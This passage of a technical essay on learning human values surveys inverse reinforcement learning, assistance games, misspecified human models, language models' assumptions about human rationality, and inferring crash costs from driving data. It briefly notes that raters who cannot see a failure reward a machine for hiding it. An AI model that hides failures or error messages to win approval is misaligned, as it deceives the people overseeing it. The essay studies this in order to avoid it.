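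Someone still has to choose which facts the person hears and in what order, and decide what separates thinking something through from being talked into it. These choices are normative assumptions too. Bob, the smoker in denial, might use the extra time to find better excuses. We also can't check a prediction about what someone would conclude after unlimited deliberation, because no one has ever done it.

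A more modest proposal is to model only the human limitations that matter for catastrophic actions. A machine could remain unsure whether someone would want a new city to resemble New York or Jakarta, as long as it understood the few weaknesses that might lead people to approve a disaster. A fairly simple description of those weaknesses might remove most of the risk. The stop-sign example gives this some support, since a rough idea of how far the driver underestimated the danger was enough to make the right choice at both junctions. But the designers would have to know in advance which weaknesses matter, and an unforeseen disaster may involve a weakness they left out.

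### Asking about what the demonstrations left out

Recent work in robotics tests how much it helps a robot to ask a person a well-chosen question. Suppose a person repeatedly guides a robot arm as it carries a cup of coffee across a table. They always keep the cup upright, but its distance from a laptop varies. The robot can't determine from these movements whether the laptop doesn't matter to the person or they were too busy with the cup to think about it.

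Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, look for this kind of gap by measuring how much each feature varies between demonstrations. They extend the Boltzmann-rational model to give the person a separate β for each feature. When β for the laptop is close to zero, the robot can learn nothing from the demonstrations about how much the laptop matters. It then says something like "I am uncertain about how to handle distance to the laptop", asks for more demonstrations, and gives more weight to what they show about the laptop.

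In a test of this, 12 people guided a real robot arm. All knew the task's four aims in advance, and each gave extra demonstrations under three conditions. The figures below show how the learned reward function changed, on a scale where 1 is the difference between the best and worst movements in the test set.

| What participants got before demonstrating again | Average change |
|---|---|
| No guidance | −0.018 |
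| A view of the robot's current attempt | −0.016 |
| A statement naming the neglected feature | +0.021 |

Extra demonstrations without a specific question made the robot slightly worse. People who watched its attempt often misidentified what it had failed to learn. But the benefit of the question came largely from the weighting. Without the weighting, the same demonstrations gave a change of −0.017, and when Merker and colleagues applied it in all three conditions, the differences between them were no longer statistically significant. They argue that the weighting is justified only when the robot has told people what to attend to. The question didn't reduce workload, and only five of the 12 participants preferred it. The researchers made sure that the question always named the right feature, so the study did not test whether the robot could identify that feature itself when working with real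 people.

The method has a more basic weakness with systematic mistakes, because it treats variation as a sign of inattention and consistency as a sign of care. A driver who always follows too closely because they overrate their brakes is very consistent, so the robot would have no reason to ask about their following distance.

Spoken comments can help where physical guidance is ambiguous. In one robot-arm test in *QuickLAP* (2025), the average error in the learned reward weights was 0.102 with physical corrections alone and 0.044 when the person's comments were added. Comments alone did just as well (0.043), although the language model that interpreted them also had a description of the correction.

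### What language models pick up from human writing

People often write about their own mistakes. They regret purchases, apologise for losing their temper and warn others about a junction where they nearly crashed. A language model's training text therefore contains many examples of people calling an action a mistake and saying what they had wanted instead. These examples provide the kind of normative assumption that cannot be inferred from behaviour alone.

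Merker and colleagues already use a language model in this way on a small scale. They gave GPT-5.2 a description of the coffee task and asked, for each of eight features, whether a typical person would expect ignoring it to lead to a clearly bad outcome. In simulation, this ruled out irrelevant objects such as an apple and a fork, so the robot could ask about things like the laptop instead, and nobody had to write down that people worry about coffee near electronics.

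Inferring what a particular person wants is harder. *GIFT* (2026) uses language models to describe the intention behind demonstrations, such as putting away valuables, so that a robot can apply it to new objects. Given demonstrations on a real robot arm, it correctly identified an iPhone as a valuable to store. *Inferring the Unspoken* (2025) also finds that putting a preference into words helps a machine plan in new surroundings. It also finds that models still struggle to recover the preference from demonstrations.

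Language models can also be wrong about how people behave. Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational Than We Really Are*, asked several models to predict people's choices in 9,831 problems involving gambles. When GPT-4o reasoned step by step, its predictions had a correlation of 0.94 with always choosing the gamble with the highest average payoff, compared with only 0.48 for people's actual choices. When the researchers asked GPT-4o to predict what monkeys would choose, its answers were closer to what people had done. The researchers suggest that editing may be partly responsible, because it removes many of the writers' errors from books and articles before publication.

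Liu and colleagues then gave the models 47 choices made by other people and asked what those people preferred. GPT-4o's conclusions correlated at 0.97 with those of human volunteers. People also overestimate how rational others are, and the models matched how people interpret each other better than they matched how people act.

GPT-4o came close to reproducing the judgements that people's shared assumptions lead to, which is encouraging for using it to supply normative assumptions. But it also reproduced the flaws in those judgements. This is worrying because an observer who gives others too much credit for rationality will misread the stop-sign driver.

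Some later models made a similar error. The Daily Star's *AI overestimates human rationality, study finds* reports that models including Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash overestimated how sophisticated people are in a game where players guess a number and have to anticipate each other's guesses. Today's best models are considerably stronger, and *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (2026) reports progress in predicting human behaviour, though in some settings models still choose very differently from people. Better prediction still would not establish which actions are mistakes. Researchers could test whether a model can identify mistakes by asking people which of their past choices they regret and checking whether the model picks the same ones.

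### Answers come from the same fallible people

The main objection to the third position is that human mistakes also affect the other kinds of evidence. Someone who misjudges a risk while driving will also misjudge it when answering a question or rating a machine's driving. Lang and colleagues showed that raters who can't see a failure will reward a machine for hiding it. Corrections can be wrong too, as when a nervous passenger grabs the wheel. Each kind of evidence needs its own model of the person, and many systems still use the standard one. *Masked IRL* (2025), for instance, combines demonstrations with spoken instructions but assumes the person is Boltzmann-rational.

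Assistance games also need a model of the human. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) points out that what a robot should conclude from an action depends on the person's entire policy, including what they would have done if they had wanted something else.

The best evidence that such a model can be obtained comes from *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025). They built an assistant that helps a player build a house in the video game Minecraft without seeing the player's plan. There are more than 10^400 possible plans, compared with fewer than 20 possible goals in earlier work. They needed simulated players to train the assistant, and compared eight kinds with real people. The table shows one of each main type.

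| Simulated player | Share of the house built after 3 minutes | After 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Approximately Boltzmann-rational | 79% | 100% |
| Imitates recorded players | 9% | 71% |
| Imitates recorded players but also plans ahead | 26% | 91% |
| Real people | 25% | 95% |

The approximately Boltzmann-rational player was also by far the worst at predicting what people would do next. The combined model needed only 18 recorded sessions with five people. Real participants rated the assistant trained on it 3.1 out of 5 for helpfulness on average, compared with 1.7 for one trained to imitate a human assistant and 4.0 for an expert human. They were impressed that when they removed one or two wrong blocks, the assistant removed the others. However, these players had the plan in front of them, so they couldn't be mistaken about what they were trying to build, even if they were slow or clumsy.

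Supporters of the third position can reply that different kinds of evidence go wrong in different ways. The stop-sign driver's behaviour implies a crash cost of 200. If the same driver says that they would gladly lose a whole day to avoid a crash, at least one of the two must be wrong, and the conflict is a reason to investigate that more recorded driving would never have provided. It doesn't show which to believe, since people also say things to look good or to avoid an argument. But it can stop the car from becoming certain of a wrong answer, as the learner that watched Alice did. The reply fails when one false belief affects all the evidence, as when the car asks the driver only whether to go.

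Laidlaw and colleagues add that an assistance game removes the incentive to deceive, because the assistant's reward depends on the person's true goal, not on how the person rates the assistant. It would gain nothing by hiding error messages. During training, though, someone has to supply the true goal, which in Minecraft was the house plan.

Assistance games have had little practical influence. In *Post-mortem-ing my earliest ML research paper, 7 years later*, Chan writes that they were too hard to apply to large models. By 2022, the usual method was reinforcement learning from human feedback, which does not represent the person as a participant or allow for their uncertainty about what they want. In a 2021 interview on AXRP, Hadfield-Menell cautioned that assistance games are mainly a tool for analysis, and that current methods could not track a machine's uncertainty well enough for highly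 capable systems.

Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues have since developed the first provably efficient learning methods for games that a person and an assistant play repeatedly, in *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*. Laidlaw and colleagues propose training chatbots the way they trained their Minecraft assistant, with one language model playing the user and another judging whether the task was done. For a coding assistant, the goal could be to pass a set of tests, some of them hidden from the user, so that the assistant would be rewarded for fixing bugs the user hadn't noticed. This would work for goals that somebody can write down as tests, but most of what people value can't be written down that way.

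## How much harm a slightly wrong model of people does

A machine that asks questions and accepts corrections still needs a model of people to interpret what they tell it, and no such model will be exact. Researchers could make steady progress by improving the model if small errors in it always led to small errors in the inferred values. But if a small error in the model could lead to a large error in the values, even an excellent model might leave the machine with badly wrong values.

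Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, prove that either can happen, depending on the conditions. Their learner uses maximum likelihood, as in the amber light example. The reward function depends on one or more unknown numbers, such as the weight a driver puts on speed. They measure the learner's error as the squared distance between the inferred numbers and the true ones. If the true weight is 1 and the learner infers 0.5, the error is 0.25.

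They measure the error in the human model by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares the probability P that the person really takes each action with the probability Q that the model gives it:

KL = sum over all actions a of P(a) × ln[P(a) / Q(a)]

The divergence is zero when the model's predictions match the person's behaviour, and it is large when the model gives a low probability to something the person often does. If a driver stops at 73% of amber lights, a model that predicts 80% has a divergence of 0.014, and one that predicts 99% has a divergence of 0.67.

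### A nearly perfect model that gets the values backwards

The negative theorem applies when actions vary continuously, as speed and steering angle do. For any human model, any set of recordings and any limit on the divergence, however small, there is a possible person who stays within that limit in every situation but for whom the learner's squared error is more than half the largest error possible. That person's most likely actions are exactly the recorded ones.

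One of their examples works well as a story about driving. A driver chooses a speed a between 0 and 1, and the reward is

a^θ × (1 − a)^(1 − θ)

A driver with θ near 0 likes to go slowly, and one with θ near 1 likes to go fast. The Boltzmann-rational model describes these drivers correctly, except that those with θ below 0.001 are a billion times more likely than it predicts to choose speeds in a tiny band at the very top of the range. A learner whose only recording shows a driver at exactly top speed infers that θ is about 1 when it is actually about 0.

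The model counts as nearly perfect because the band can be as narrow as we like. If it covers half a trillionth of the range, a slow driver lands in it about once in 3,400 choices, and the divergence is only about 0.006. But then almost any other recording of the same driver would have shown a different speed. Hong and colleagues think such cases are unlikely in practice, because the proof places the person's quirks at exactly the actions that someone happened to record. That seems right, since people's biases don't depend on which of their actions are recorded.

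### When a better model limits the error

The positive theorem gives an upper limit on the error:

average squared reward error ≤ (2/c) × average KL divergence

The average on the left is over the recordings the person might produce, and the average on the right is over the situations the person actually meets. The model's errors about situations that never arise therefore don't raise the limit, however large they are.

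The number c comes from an assumption called strong log-concavity. It requires the logarithm of an action's probability, plotted against the unknown reward parameter, to bend downwards everywhere, and c is the least it bends. If the curve is nearly straight anywhere, c is close to zero, and a small error in predicted behaviour can correspond to a large error in the inferred value. The assumption also means that once an action becomes less likely as the parameter rises, it cannot become more likely again. For example, someone who prefers chocolate to vanilla will not switch to vanilla because chocolate gets even better.

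The amber-light example shows how much depends on c. If the driver's β is 1 but the learner assumes it is 2, the learner infers a gap in value of 0.5 instead of 1, a squared error of 0.25. At the true gap, the learner's model predicts that the driver stops 88% of the time instead of 73%, a divergence of 0.083. For a choice between two actions, the curvature of the Boltzmann log-likelihood has magnitude β²p(1 − p), where p is the probability of stopping.

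| What the learner knows about the gap beforehand | c | Limit on the squared error | Actual squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| It lies between −1 and 1 | 0.197 | 0.84 | 0.25 |
| It lies between −5 and 5 | 0.00018 | about 910 | 0.25 |

The second limit is useless because no error in that range could exceed 100 anyway. When the stakes may be high, c is tiny, because people who care a lot about something act almost the same as people who care enormously. The guarantee is therefore weakest for outcomes like crashes.

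Strong log-concavity can also fail. Hong and colleagues describe a three-by-three grid in which moving up from the centre is the best choice when the reward parameter is between 0 and 4 or between 6 and 10, but not when it is between 4 and 6.

### A bound of 80

Hong and colleagues also work out how large the divergence can be for particular biases. For a short-sighted person, whose discount factor γ* differs from the value γ̃ that the learner assumes, it is at most

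2 × (number of actions) × (maximum reward) × |γ̃ − γ*| / [(1 − γ̃)(1 − γ*)]

With four actions, a maximum reward of 1, an assumed discount factor of 0.95 and a true one of 0.90, this comes to

2 × 4 × 1 × 0.05 / (0.05 × 0.10) = 80

Assigning each of the four actions a probability of 25% gives a divergence of at most ln 4, or about 1.39, so a limit of 80 does not establish that the model predicts better than guessing. The limit would fall to 1.39 only if the true discount factor were within about 0.0004 of the assumed one. The positive theorem multiplies any such limit by 2/c to bound the error in the reward.

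The limit for false beliefs about what actions lead to is similar. With the same four actions and a discount factor of 0.95, it is 3,200 times the largest error in the believed probabilities. A slightly wrong belief can also change behaviour greatly. The stop-sign driver's estimate of the crash risk was off by less than 0.05 percentage points, but given the true penalty for a crash, the learner's model predicts that the driver rolls through 1.8% of the time instead of 71%. The divergence is about 2.3, so the learner's model of that driver was substantially wrong by this measure.

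These limits are ceilings, and the real divergence may be far below them. Only experiments can show how far.

### Grids, a lunar lander and ten people

Hong and colleagues began with three small grids in which a simulated person could head past squares of lava for a distant goal worth 3, or settle for a nearer waypoint worth 1. Each move had a 30% chance of going in the wrong direction. The learner knew everything except the value of the goal. Some simulated people underestimated the chance of a wrong move, so they took the dangerous route too readily. Others were short-sighted and settled for the waypoint. Strengthening either bias increased both the divergence and the reward error, but the reward error grew less than proportionally to the divergence, and small divergences always came with small reward errors.

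The same pattern appeared in Lunar Lander, where the unknown number was the horizontal position of the landing pad. One group of simulated pilots misjudged how far a burst of thrust would carry them sideways, and another had not finished learning to fly.

For the test with real people, Hong and colleagues collected flights from ten volunteers and trained one network to imitate all of them. The volunteers tended to allow too little for gravity and crashed before they had moved far enough sideways. They built human models by mixing this imitation with a near-optimal pilot in different proportions. The more closely the model matched the volunteers, the more accurately the learner located the pad, with no sudden jumps in the error.

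This is encouraging, but the test was easy. The learner had only one number to find. The models improved by moving in a straight line towards the right answer, whereas a researcher who corrects one bias usually leaves others in place, and may remove a bias that was partly cancelling out another. Pooling the volunteers into one policy also removed the differences between them.

### Which errors each standard model tolerates

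In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2023) ask which errors do no harm. Suppose a learner with unlimited data assumes one model of human behaviour while people actually follow another. The assumed model is robust to that error if the learner is certain to infer a reward function equivalent to the true one. The definition also requires that the learner succeeds when its model is correct, and that people never behave in a way its model rules out.

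Two reward functions are equivalent in a loose sense if they have the same best policies, and in a stricter sense if they rank all policies in the same order. The stricter standard matters if a machine has to choose between imperfect options.

| Human model | Errors that leave the best policies the same | Errors that leave the whole ranking the same |
|---|---|---|
| People always act optimally | None | None |
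| People are Boltzmann-rational | Any pattern of mistakes in which the best action is still the most likely and every action has some chance | A wrong β only |
| People trade off reward against keeping their choices varied (maximum causal entropy) | Some, but with no simple description | A wrong weight on variety only |

Under the looser standard, the Boltzmann-rational model tolerates large departures from its assumptions. A driver could make serious mistakes more often than trivial ones, contrary to the model's assumption, and the learner would still find the best policy as long as the driver chose the right action more often than any other single action. This makes precise the idea that random mistakes are harmless. It doesn't cover a driver who usually rolls through a junction where stopping is better.

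A wrong β is harmless by both standards because it only rescales the rewards. The learner at the amber light inferred a gap of 0.5 instead of 1, but still ranked stopping as better. Assuming too high a β did cause harm in some earlier simulations, but the proof assumes a learner that has unlimited data and can rescale every reward.

Under all three models, the learner is no longer guaranteed to find even the best policies if the discount factor or the beliefs about what actions lead to are wrong. Skalse and Abate noted that they had required an exact match and that values close to the truth would presumably give similar results, but they left that question for later work.

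### Why "close" may not be close enough

Skalse and Abate answered the question a year later in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), and the presumption turned out to be wrong in the worst case. They replace the yes-or-no test with a distance between reward functions. To calculate it, they remove every part of each reward function that has no effect on how it ranks policies, scale the remainders to a standard size, and take half the distance between them. The result is 0 if the two reward functions rank all policies identically and 1 if they rank them in exactly the opposite order.

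By this measure, any error in the assumed discount factor is unsafe. However small the error, a learner using any of the standard models cannot guarantee a distance below 0.5 between the two reward functions. If we picture them as arrows, that distance is an angle of 60 degrees, and unrelated reward functions would be 90 degrees apart.

The reason goes back to the payments for joining and leaving the ring road, which cancel out and so leave no trace in a driver's behaviour. They cancel exactly only at one discount factor. Suppose the learner assumes 0.95 and attaches a value h of 100,000 to being on the ring road, adding

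0.95 × h(next state) − h(current state)

to the reward at every step. Under its own assumption this changes nothing, so the reward function with the payments fits the recordings as well as the one without. Now let a planner use the reward function with the true discount factor, 0.949. Each step that ends on the ring road now carries an uncancelled bonus of

(0.95 − 0.949) × 100,000 = 100

which could outweigh everything the driver cares about. A smaller error in the discount factor would need a larger h to do the same damage, but nothing in the recordings limits h. If the planner uses the learner's discount factor instead, the problem remains, because the driver's true reward function could be the one with the hidden payments.

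Wrong probabilities cause similar trouble when the reward may depend on how an action turns out. A learner that estimates the risk of a crash at 1 in 2,000 can add 1,000,000 to the reward for crashing and subtract about 500 from the reward for getting through safely without changing the average reward it calculates. If the real risk is 1 in 1,000, the same change overstates the average reward per attempt by about 500.

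Skalse and Abate prove an even more general result about small errors in observed behaviour. In every human model where a slight change in the reward causes only a slight change in behaviour, including the Boltzmann-rational model, two people can behave almost identically and have opposite values. Suppose stopping at an amber light is worth 0.01 more than driving through to one driver, and 0.01 less to another. With β = 1, the first driver stops at 50.25% of amber lights and the second at 49.75%, so a learner that is off by half a percentage point in the stopping rate can confuse them.

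They suggest that restricting which reward functions the learner may consider could prevent some of these failures. In an extreme case from their earlier paper, only a single kind of event carries any reward, so the discount factor doesn't affect which policy is best, and getting it wrong does no harm. A designer might instead forbid hidden rewards that are enormous compared with the rest of the reward. But the restricted set has to contain the person's true reward function, which the designer doesn't know.

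### Is the person teaching or just doing the task?

A robot's model of a person can also be wrong about what the person is trying to do. In an assistance game, the person may choose actions to teach the robot. *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) compares a robot that expects teaching with a literal robot, which assumes that the person is simply doing the task.

Suppose a robot is learning whether it may walk on the grass, and starts by giving each answer a probability of 1/2. A person who is allowed on the grass and is just going somewhere takes the grass or the pavement equally often. A person who wants to teach the robot that grass is allowed always takes the grass. The robot sees someone take the pavement. If it assumes the person is just going somewhere, it lowers its probability that grass is allowed to 1/3. If it assumes the person is teaching, it lowers the probability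 to zero. If the person was not thinking about the robot, the second assumption has made the robot rule out a possibility that still has a probability of 1/3.

Milli and Dragan prove that this imbalance holds in every game where the person and the robot share the same payoff. From best to worst, the combinations are:

1. a person who teaches and a robot that expects teaching
2. a person who teaches and a literal robot
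3. a person who just does the task and a literal robot
4. a person who just does the task and a robot that expects teaching

Some of these four combinations may tie. The proof of the ranking compares each combination with the next. A robot that expects teaching is by definition the best partner for a person who teaches, so the first combination does at least as well as the second. With a literal robot, a person who teaches does at least as well as one who just does the task, so the second does at least as well as the third. A literal robot is the best partner for a person who just does the task, so the third does at least as well as the fourth. A robot that wrongly assumes the person is just doing the task therefore does at least as well as one that wrongly assumes the person is teaching.

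They tested this on data from an earlier experiment in which 60 people earned two cents a point for moving around a grid. Reaching the goal earned 10 points, and each of three tile colours was either safe or took away 2 points, so there were eight possible reward functions. Some participants only had to score well themselves. Others knew that a learner would watch them and that the learner's points would be added to their own. The literal robot identified the right reward function more often than the other robot when people were just doing the task, and did slightly better when they were trying to teach, although the second difference was not statistically significant.

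The teaching model was good by the usual standards, and earlier researchers had chosen its settings to match these same participants. But only 70% of the people who were supposed to be teaching fitted it better than they fitted the literal model. When Milli and Dragan simulated a similar mixture of people, the robot that expected teaching fell to 90% accuracy, while the literal robot was hardly affected. That drop of about ten percentage points was too small to explain why the robot that expected teaching did worse with real people, so they conclude that people also departed from the model in ways nobody had identified.

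They then gave that robot a model in which people mix teaching with ordinary behaviour. The new model predicted people's actions much better, but the robot's guesses about the reward did not improve.

A model that predicts behaviour better can lead to worse inferences about the people behind it. For example, a learner might have nine recordings, three of hurried drivers and six of cautious ones. Two of the hurried drivers speed and one drives at the limit. Two of the cautious drivers keep to the limit and four go slower. One model matches these proportions exactly. Another wrongly puts two-thirds of cautious drivers at the limit, which makes the recordings as a whole only a quarter as probable. The learner must infer which kind of driver produced each recording, and assumes that the two kinds are equally common. Only the three recordings at the limit are in doubt. For each of these, the accurate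 model gives both kinds a probability of one-half. The inaccurate model gives "cautious" a probability of two-thirds, and "cautious" happens to be right for two of the three. The less accurate model therefore gives the true answers a higher combined probability, 0.148 compared with 0.125.

The mistaken model does better only because its error offsets another, the false assumption that hurried and cautious drivers are equally common. That makes the example less alarming, but any real learner will have several slightly wrong assumptions at once. The example also qualifies a claim by Hong and colleagues that refining the human model will steadily improve the inferred reward. Their theorem shows that the upper bound on the error falls as the model improves, but the error itself can still rise within that bound.

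### More recordings of a mistaken expert

Collecting more data is the usual remedy for a poor estimate, and choosing which data to collect can reduce the amount needed. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) describes a learner that chooses to watch an expert in the environments expected to reveal most about the parts of the reward that are still uncertain. In tests on random mazes, a version of this method performed as well with 20 recordings as taking the mazes in turn did with 100.

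They measure performance by regret. A planner pursues the inferred reward function, and they calculate how much value it loses according to the true one. If the expert is slightly mistaken, then up to constant factors

regret ≤ (a term that shrinks as recordings accumulate) + (the expert's own regret)

The second term remains however many recordings are used. A new environment may add a third term, caused by aspects of the reward that none of the training environments could reveal.

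This result is useful for anyone who wants a machine to do roughly as well as a competent person, because the planner's loss stays in proportion to the expert's. When the only problem is that the expert is more or less consistent than the learner assumed, the upper limit on the planner's loss grows with the square of the mismatch. Doubling the mismatch quadruples the limit, although the loss itself may grow faster or slower. The result is less useful for building a machine that outperforms people, because it doesn't guarantee that the planner avoids any of the expert's mistakes.

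The result also applies only to experts who are "slightly mistaken" in a specific sense. Some reward function close to the true one must explain everything they do in every environment. Someone who acts as if a crash carried a penalty of 200, when their true penalty is 10,000, does not qualify. The simulated experts in the main experiments followed the learner's model exactly, so the evidence about mistaken experts comes from a proof, not from a test on people.

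### How all of these results can be true

Read quickly, the papers seem to disagree about whether small errors stay small. They are answering different questions.

| Result | How it measures the learner's error | What it covers | Do small errors in the human model stay small? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues, negative theorem | Squared distance between reward parameters | The worst possible person for a given set of recordings | Not always |
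| Hong and colleagues, positive theorem | Squared distance between reward parameters | The average over recordings, with one best-fitting reward function and strong log-concavity | Yes, in proportion to 2/c |
| Skalse and Abate in 2024 | Difference in how the reward functions rank policies | Every reward function that fits the behaviour | Not always |
| Villin and colleagues | Value lost by a planner that pursues the inferred reward | Experts whose behaviour a nearby reward function explains | Yes, but the expert's own loss remains |

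The average harm can be small even when a few cases are terrible. Most people could be like the volunteers in the Lunar Lander test, while a few resemble the driver who is oddly drawn to top speed. A company that wants good recommendations can probably accept those exceptions, but a carmaker has to worry about them.

The positive theorem also assumes that only one reward function fits the data best. Hong and colleagues set ambiguity aside as a separate problem. Skalse and Abate allow it, and their ring-road example depends on it entirely, because the learner has to choose between a sensible reward function and an equally well-fitting one that includes a reward of 100,000. A real learner always has some way of breaking such ties. If it prefers small rewards, it will probably avoid that particular mistake, but then that preference determines the choice because the data cannot.

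The choice of measure matters just as much. The two drivers who stop at 50.25% and 49.75% of amber lights have opposite preferences, so confusing them is the largest possible error on Skalse and Abate's scale. But the squared error is only 0.0004, and a car that acts on the wrong preference loses 0.01 at each light. With the wrong β, the squared error was 0.25, but the ranking of policies was unchanged, so the car would lose nothing.

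Regret seems the most relevant of these measures, since it measures how much worse off a machine's choices leave the person. Hong and colleagues avoided it because it depends on where the machine will be used, and some environments magnify small differences between reward functions. For example, if a reward function wrongly adds 0.01 for each step a car stays on some road, the effect on a short trip is trivial. But if the car can stay there forever and the discount factor is 0.999, the bonus adds up to 10.

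### An experiment that could settle it

Neither side has shown which case real people resemble. The results from volunteers playing Lunar Lander support the optimists, but the learner had to infer only one number. The coloured-tile experiment gives some support to the pessimists, since using a model that predicted people's behaviour much better did not improve inference, but there were only eight reward functions to choose from.

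A decisive experiment would need values that the researchers know and the learner doesn't. They could arrange this by paying people per point, as in the coloured-tile task. The new task, which could use a driving simulator, should have several unknown rewards, including a rare and very large penalty. People should have to judge the probability of that penalty themselves, so that their biases are their own rather than programmed in.

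The researchers would then fit a series of human models, each adding a known feature of human psychology, such as impatience, false beliefs about risk or limited planning. For every participant they would record how well each model predicted new behaviour, how far the inferred rewards were from the real ones, and how much a planner lost by pursuing the inferred rewards, both on the same roads and on new ones with different hazards. They should also collect all the reward functions that fit a participant about as well as the best one, and report the worst cases as well as the average.

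If Hong and colleagues are right about people, the planner's losses should fall towards zero for nearly everyone as the predictions improve. If real people resemble the worst cases, the models will predict some participants almost perfectly, but the planners will still do them serious harm, most likely on the new roads. The experiment would not show that the same holds for values nobody can set with a payment, such as how much someone's own safety matters to them. But if the method failed even when the right answer was known, it would be hard to trust with those values.

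## What recorded driving can teach about avoiding crashes

Driving ought to be one of the easiest subjects for a machine that learns from people. The task is narrow, and getting from A to B is Christiano's own example of something IRL can do. Most drivers are competent most of the time. The rules are explicit, and engineers can mark speed limits, stop lines and traffic lights on a digital map. They can also program a computer to recognise a crash by checking whether the outlines of two vehicles overlap, whereas nobody can write a comparable test for a badly designed city.

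Dangerous driving, like rolling through the stop sign, can look safe for years. Whether a car could learn to do better from recordings depends partly on how much information they contain about disasters.

### Fatal crashes in a million miles

NHTSA's *Quick Facts 2024*, from the US road safety agency, lists 36,297 fatal crashes in 2024, when Americans drove 3.294 trillion miles. That gives

36,297 / 3,294,031 million miles ≈ 0.011 fatal crashes per million miles

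The figure for a single recorded car is a little higher, because some fatal crashes involve several vehicles. The National Safety Council (NSC) reproduces the agency's count of 55,620 drivers in those crashes. That is 0.017 drivers per million miles, or one for every 59 million. A company with a million miles of recordings therefore has about a 98% chance of having recorded no fatal crash. It would need about 177 million miles for a 95% chance of recording at least one.

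Even this probably overstates what a company would record. Crashes involving a drunk driver caused 30% of the deaths in 2024, and speeding played a part in 29%, so a company that records sober, careful drivers should see fewer deaths. The death rate is also falling. NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate in 2025* (2026) estimates it at 1.10 per 100 million miles, down from 1.19 the year before.

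Minor crashes are much more common. At the 2024 rate, a car would be in about three police-reported crashes per million miles. A learner could infer from these crashes that drivers want to avoid minor damage, but not how much more they would want to avoid killing someone.

A recording of a fatal crash might not help much either. A learner using the Boltzmann-rational model would treat the driver's failure as slight evidence that the driver didn't mind crashing. How much trouble people take to avoid a crash would be better evidence, and every mile of recordings could contain some.

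### Carefulness as a measure of danger

People often take the same route around a puddle as they would around a hole in the ground, so an observer who sees only the route can't tell which would have hurt them. Hanslope and Aitchison (2023), in *Imitating careful experts to avoid catastrophic events*, argue that ordinary IRL has this problem with catastrophes in general, because many different penalties lead to the same best behaviour. They propose also looking at how carefully people act.

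They tested it on a grid of four squares by six with a cliff along one edge and a goal at the end of the cliff. Falling off ended the game with a very large penalty. Each move had a small cost and could go in a random direction, but the player could pay to be more careful. At carefulness level c, the chance of moving as intended was

1 − 2^(−c)

and the cost of the move rose in proportion to c.

This lets us estimate the size of the penalty from how careful someone is. Suppose each extra level of care takes away 1 point, and a slip beside the cliff takes away L points on average. Going from level 9 to level 10 reduces the chance of a slip by 1/1,024, so it is worthwhile only if L is above 1,024. Going on to level 11 is worthwhile only if L is above 2,048. If someone chooses level 10, we can therefore infer that L is between 1,024 and 2,048, whereas from seeing them keep away from the edge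 we could infer only that L is above some minimum.

As a baseline, Hanslope and Aitchison used a maximum entropy method that is guaranteed to recover the reward from unlimited data. They gave it 10,000 simulated games without the carefulness option. It found the cliff and the goal but greatly underestimated the penalty for falling. When the game offered 14 levels of carefulness, a different algorithm learned how severe the penalty was from 100 games played by a perfect simulated player. One of the researchers then played ten games, holding down a key for longer to move more carefully. The rewards inferred from these games varied a lot but still included a severe penalty for falling.

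The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of carefulness, because the baseline also used a different algorithm and its moves never went astray. The algorithm used with the simulated player also favours large differences in reward, up to a maximum of 1,000 that the researchers set, which may explain some of the severity it found. The only human player was an expert who understood the game and stated a level of carefulness with every move, which drivers don't do. Hanslope and Aitchison suggest using the speed of people's actions as a substitute for stated carefulness, but a driver may slow down for a speed camera as well as for a child.

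How careful people are also depends on how much danger they think they are in. If the driver at the stop sign underestimates the risk fifty-fold, the same calculation would lead them to choose a level of carefulness five or six levels too low. A learner that assumed the driver had judged the risk correctly would again conclude that they hardly mind crashing. The method helps with dangers that people recognise, which probably covers a good deal of driving, but not with those they overlook.

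### Planning for the worst plausible reward

A car that can't determine how bad a crash is could at least work out how much harm its uncertainty might do. Brown and Niekum (2017), in *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give a way to calculate this for any policy, however the car came by it:

1. Use the Boltzmann-rational model to draw a large sample of reward functions, with those that explain the demonstrations better appearing more often.
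2. For each one, calculate how much value the car's policy would lose compared with the best policy for that reward function.
3. Sort the losses and read off a high percentile, such as the 95th, with a small allowance for the size of the sample.

With 1,000 sampled reward functions, the 961st smallest loss is a 95% confidence bound on the 95th percentile of the loss. The method leaves out the most extreme reward functions because allowing for every possible one gives a bound too loose to be useful. In 200 random grid worlds, a single demonstration gave a bound that was 0.94 too high on average and was at least as high as the true loss 98% of the time. An earlier formula gave a bound that was 143 too high, and would have needed 23,146 demonstrations to do as well.

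Brown and Niekum also tried the method on a simulated motorway. The learner saw one short recording of collision-free driving and had to rank three policies. One never hit anything but preferred the right-hand lane, another ignored other cars, and the third aimed at them. For comparison, they calculated a worst-case bound from how often each policy drove in each lane or collided.

| Policy | Average collisions | Bound from feature frequencies | Bound from plausible rewards |
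|---|---|---|---|
| Safe, prefers the right lane | 0 | 5.51 | 0.85 |
| Ignores other cars | 13.65 | 1.93 | 1.09 |
| Tries to hit other cars | 42.75 | 4.11 | 2.44 |

The frequency method ranks the safe policy last. A car is always in some lane but only occasionally in a collision, so the method gives more weight to an unusual choice of lane than to hitting people. The other method uses what the recorded driver did when a collision was possible, and it ranks the policies correctly.

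A car can also use the bound to choose what to do. For the car that gives a 90% probability to a crash cost of 200 and 10% to a cost of 10,000, rolling through the quiet junction looked better on average than stopping. But there is a 10% probability that the higher cost is right and rolling loses 4, so the 95th-percentile loss from rolling is 4. Stopping loses at most 0.9, so a car that minimises the 95th-percentile loss will stop.

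If the probability of the higher cost were only 4%, the same rule would miss it. Rolling would be the right choice in 96% of cases, so its 95th-percentile loss would be zero and the car would roll. Averaging the losses in the worst 5% of cases would be safer for catastrophes, and gives 3.2 for rolling and 0.9 for stopping. Brown and Niekum mention a measure of this kind as a possible replacement.

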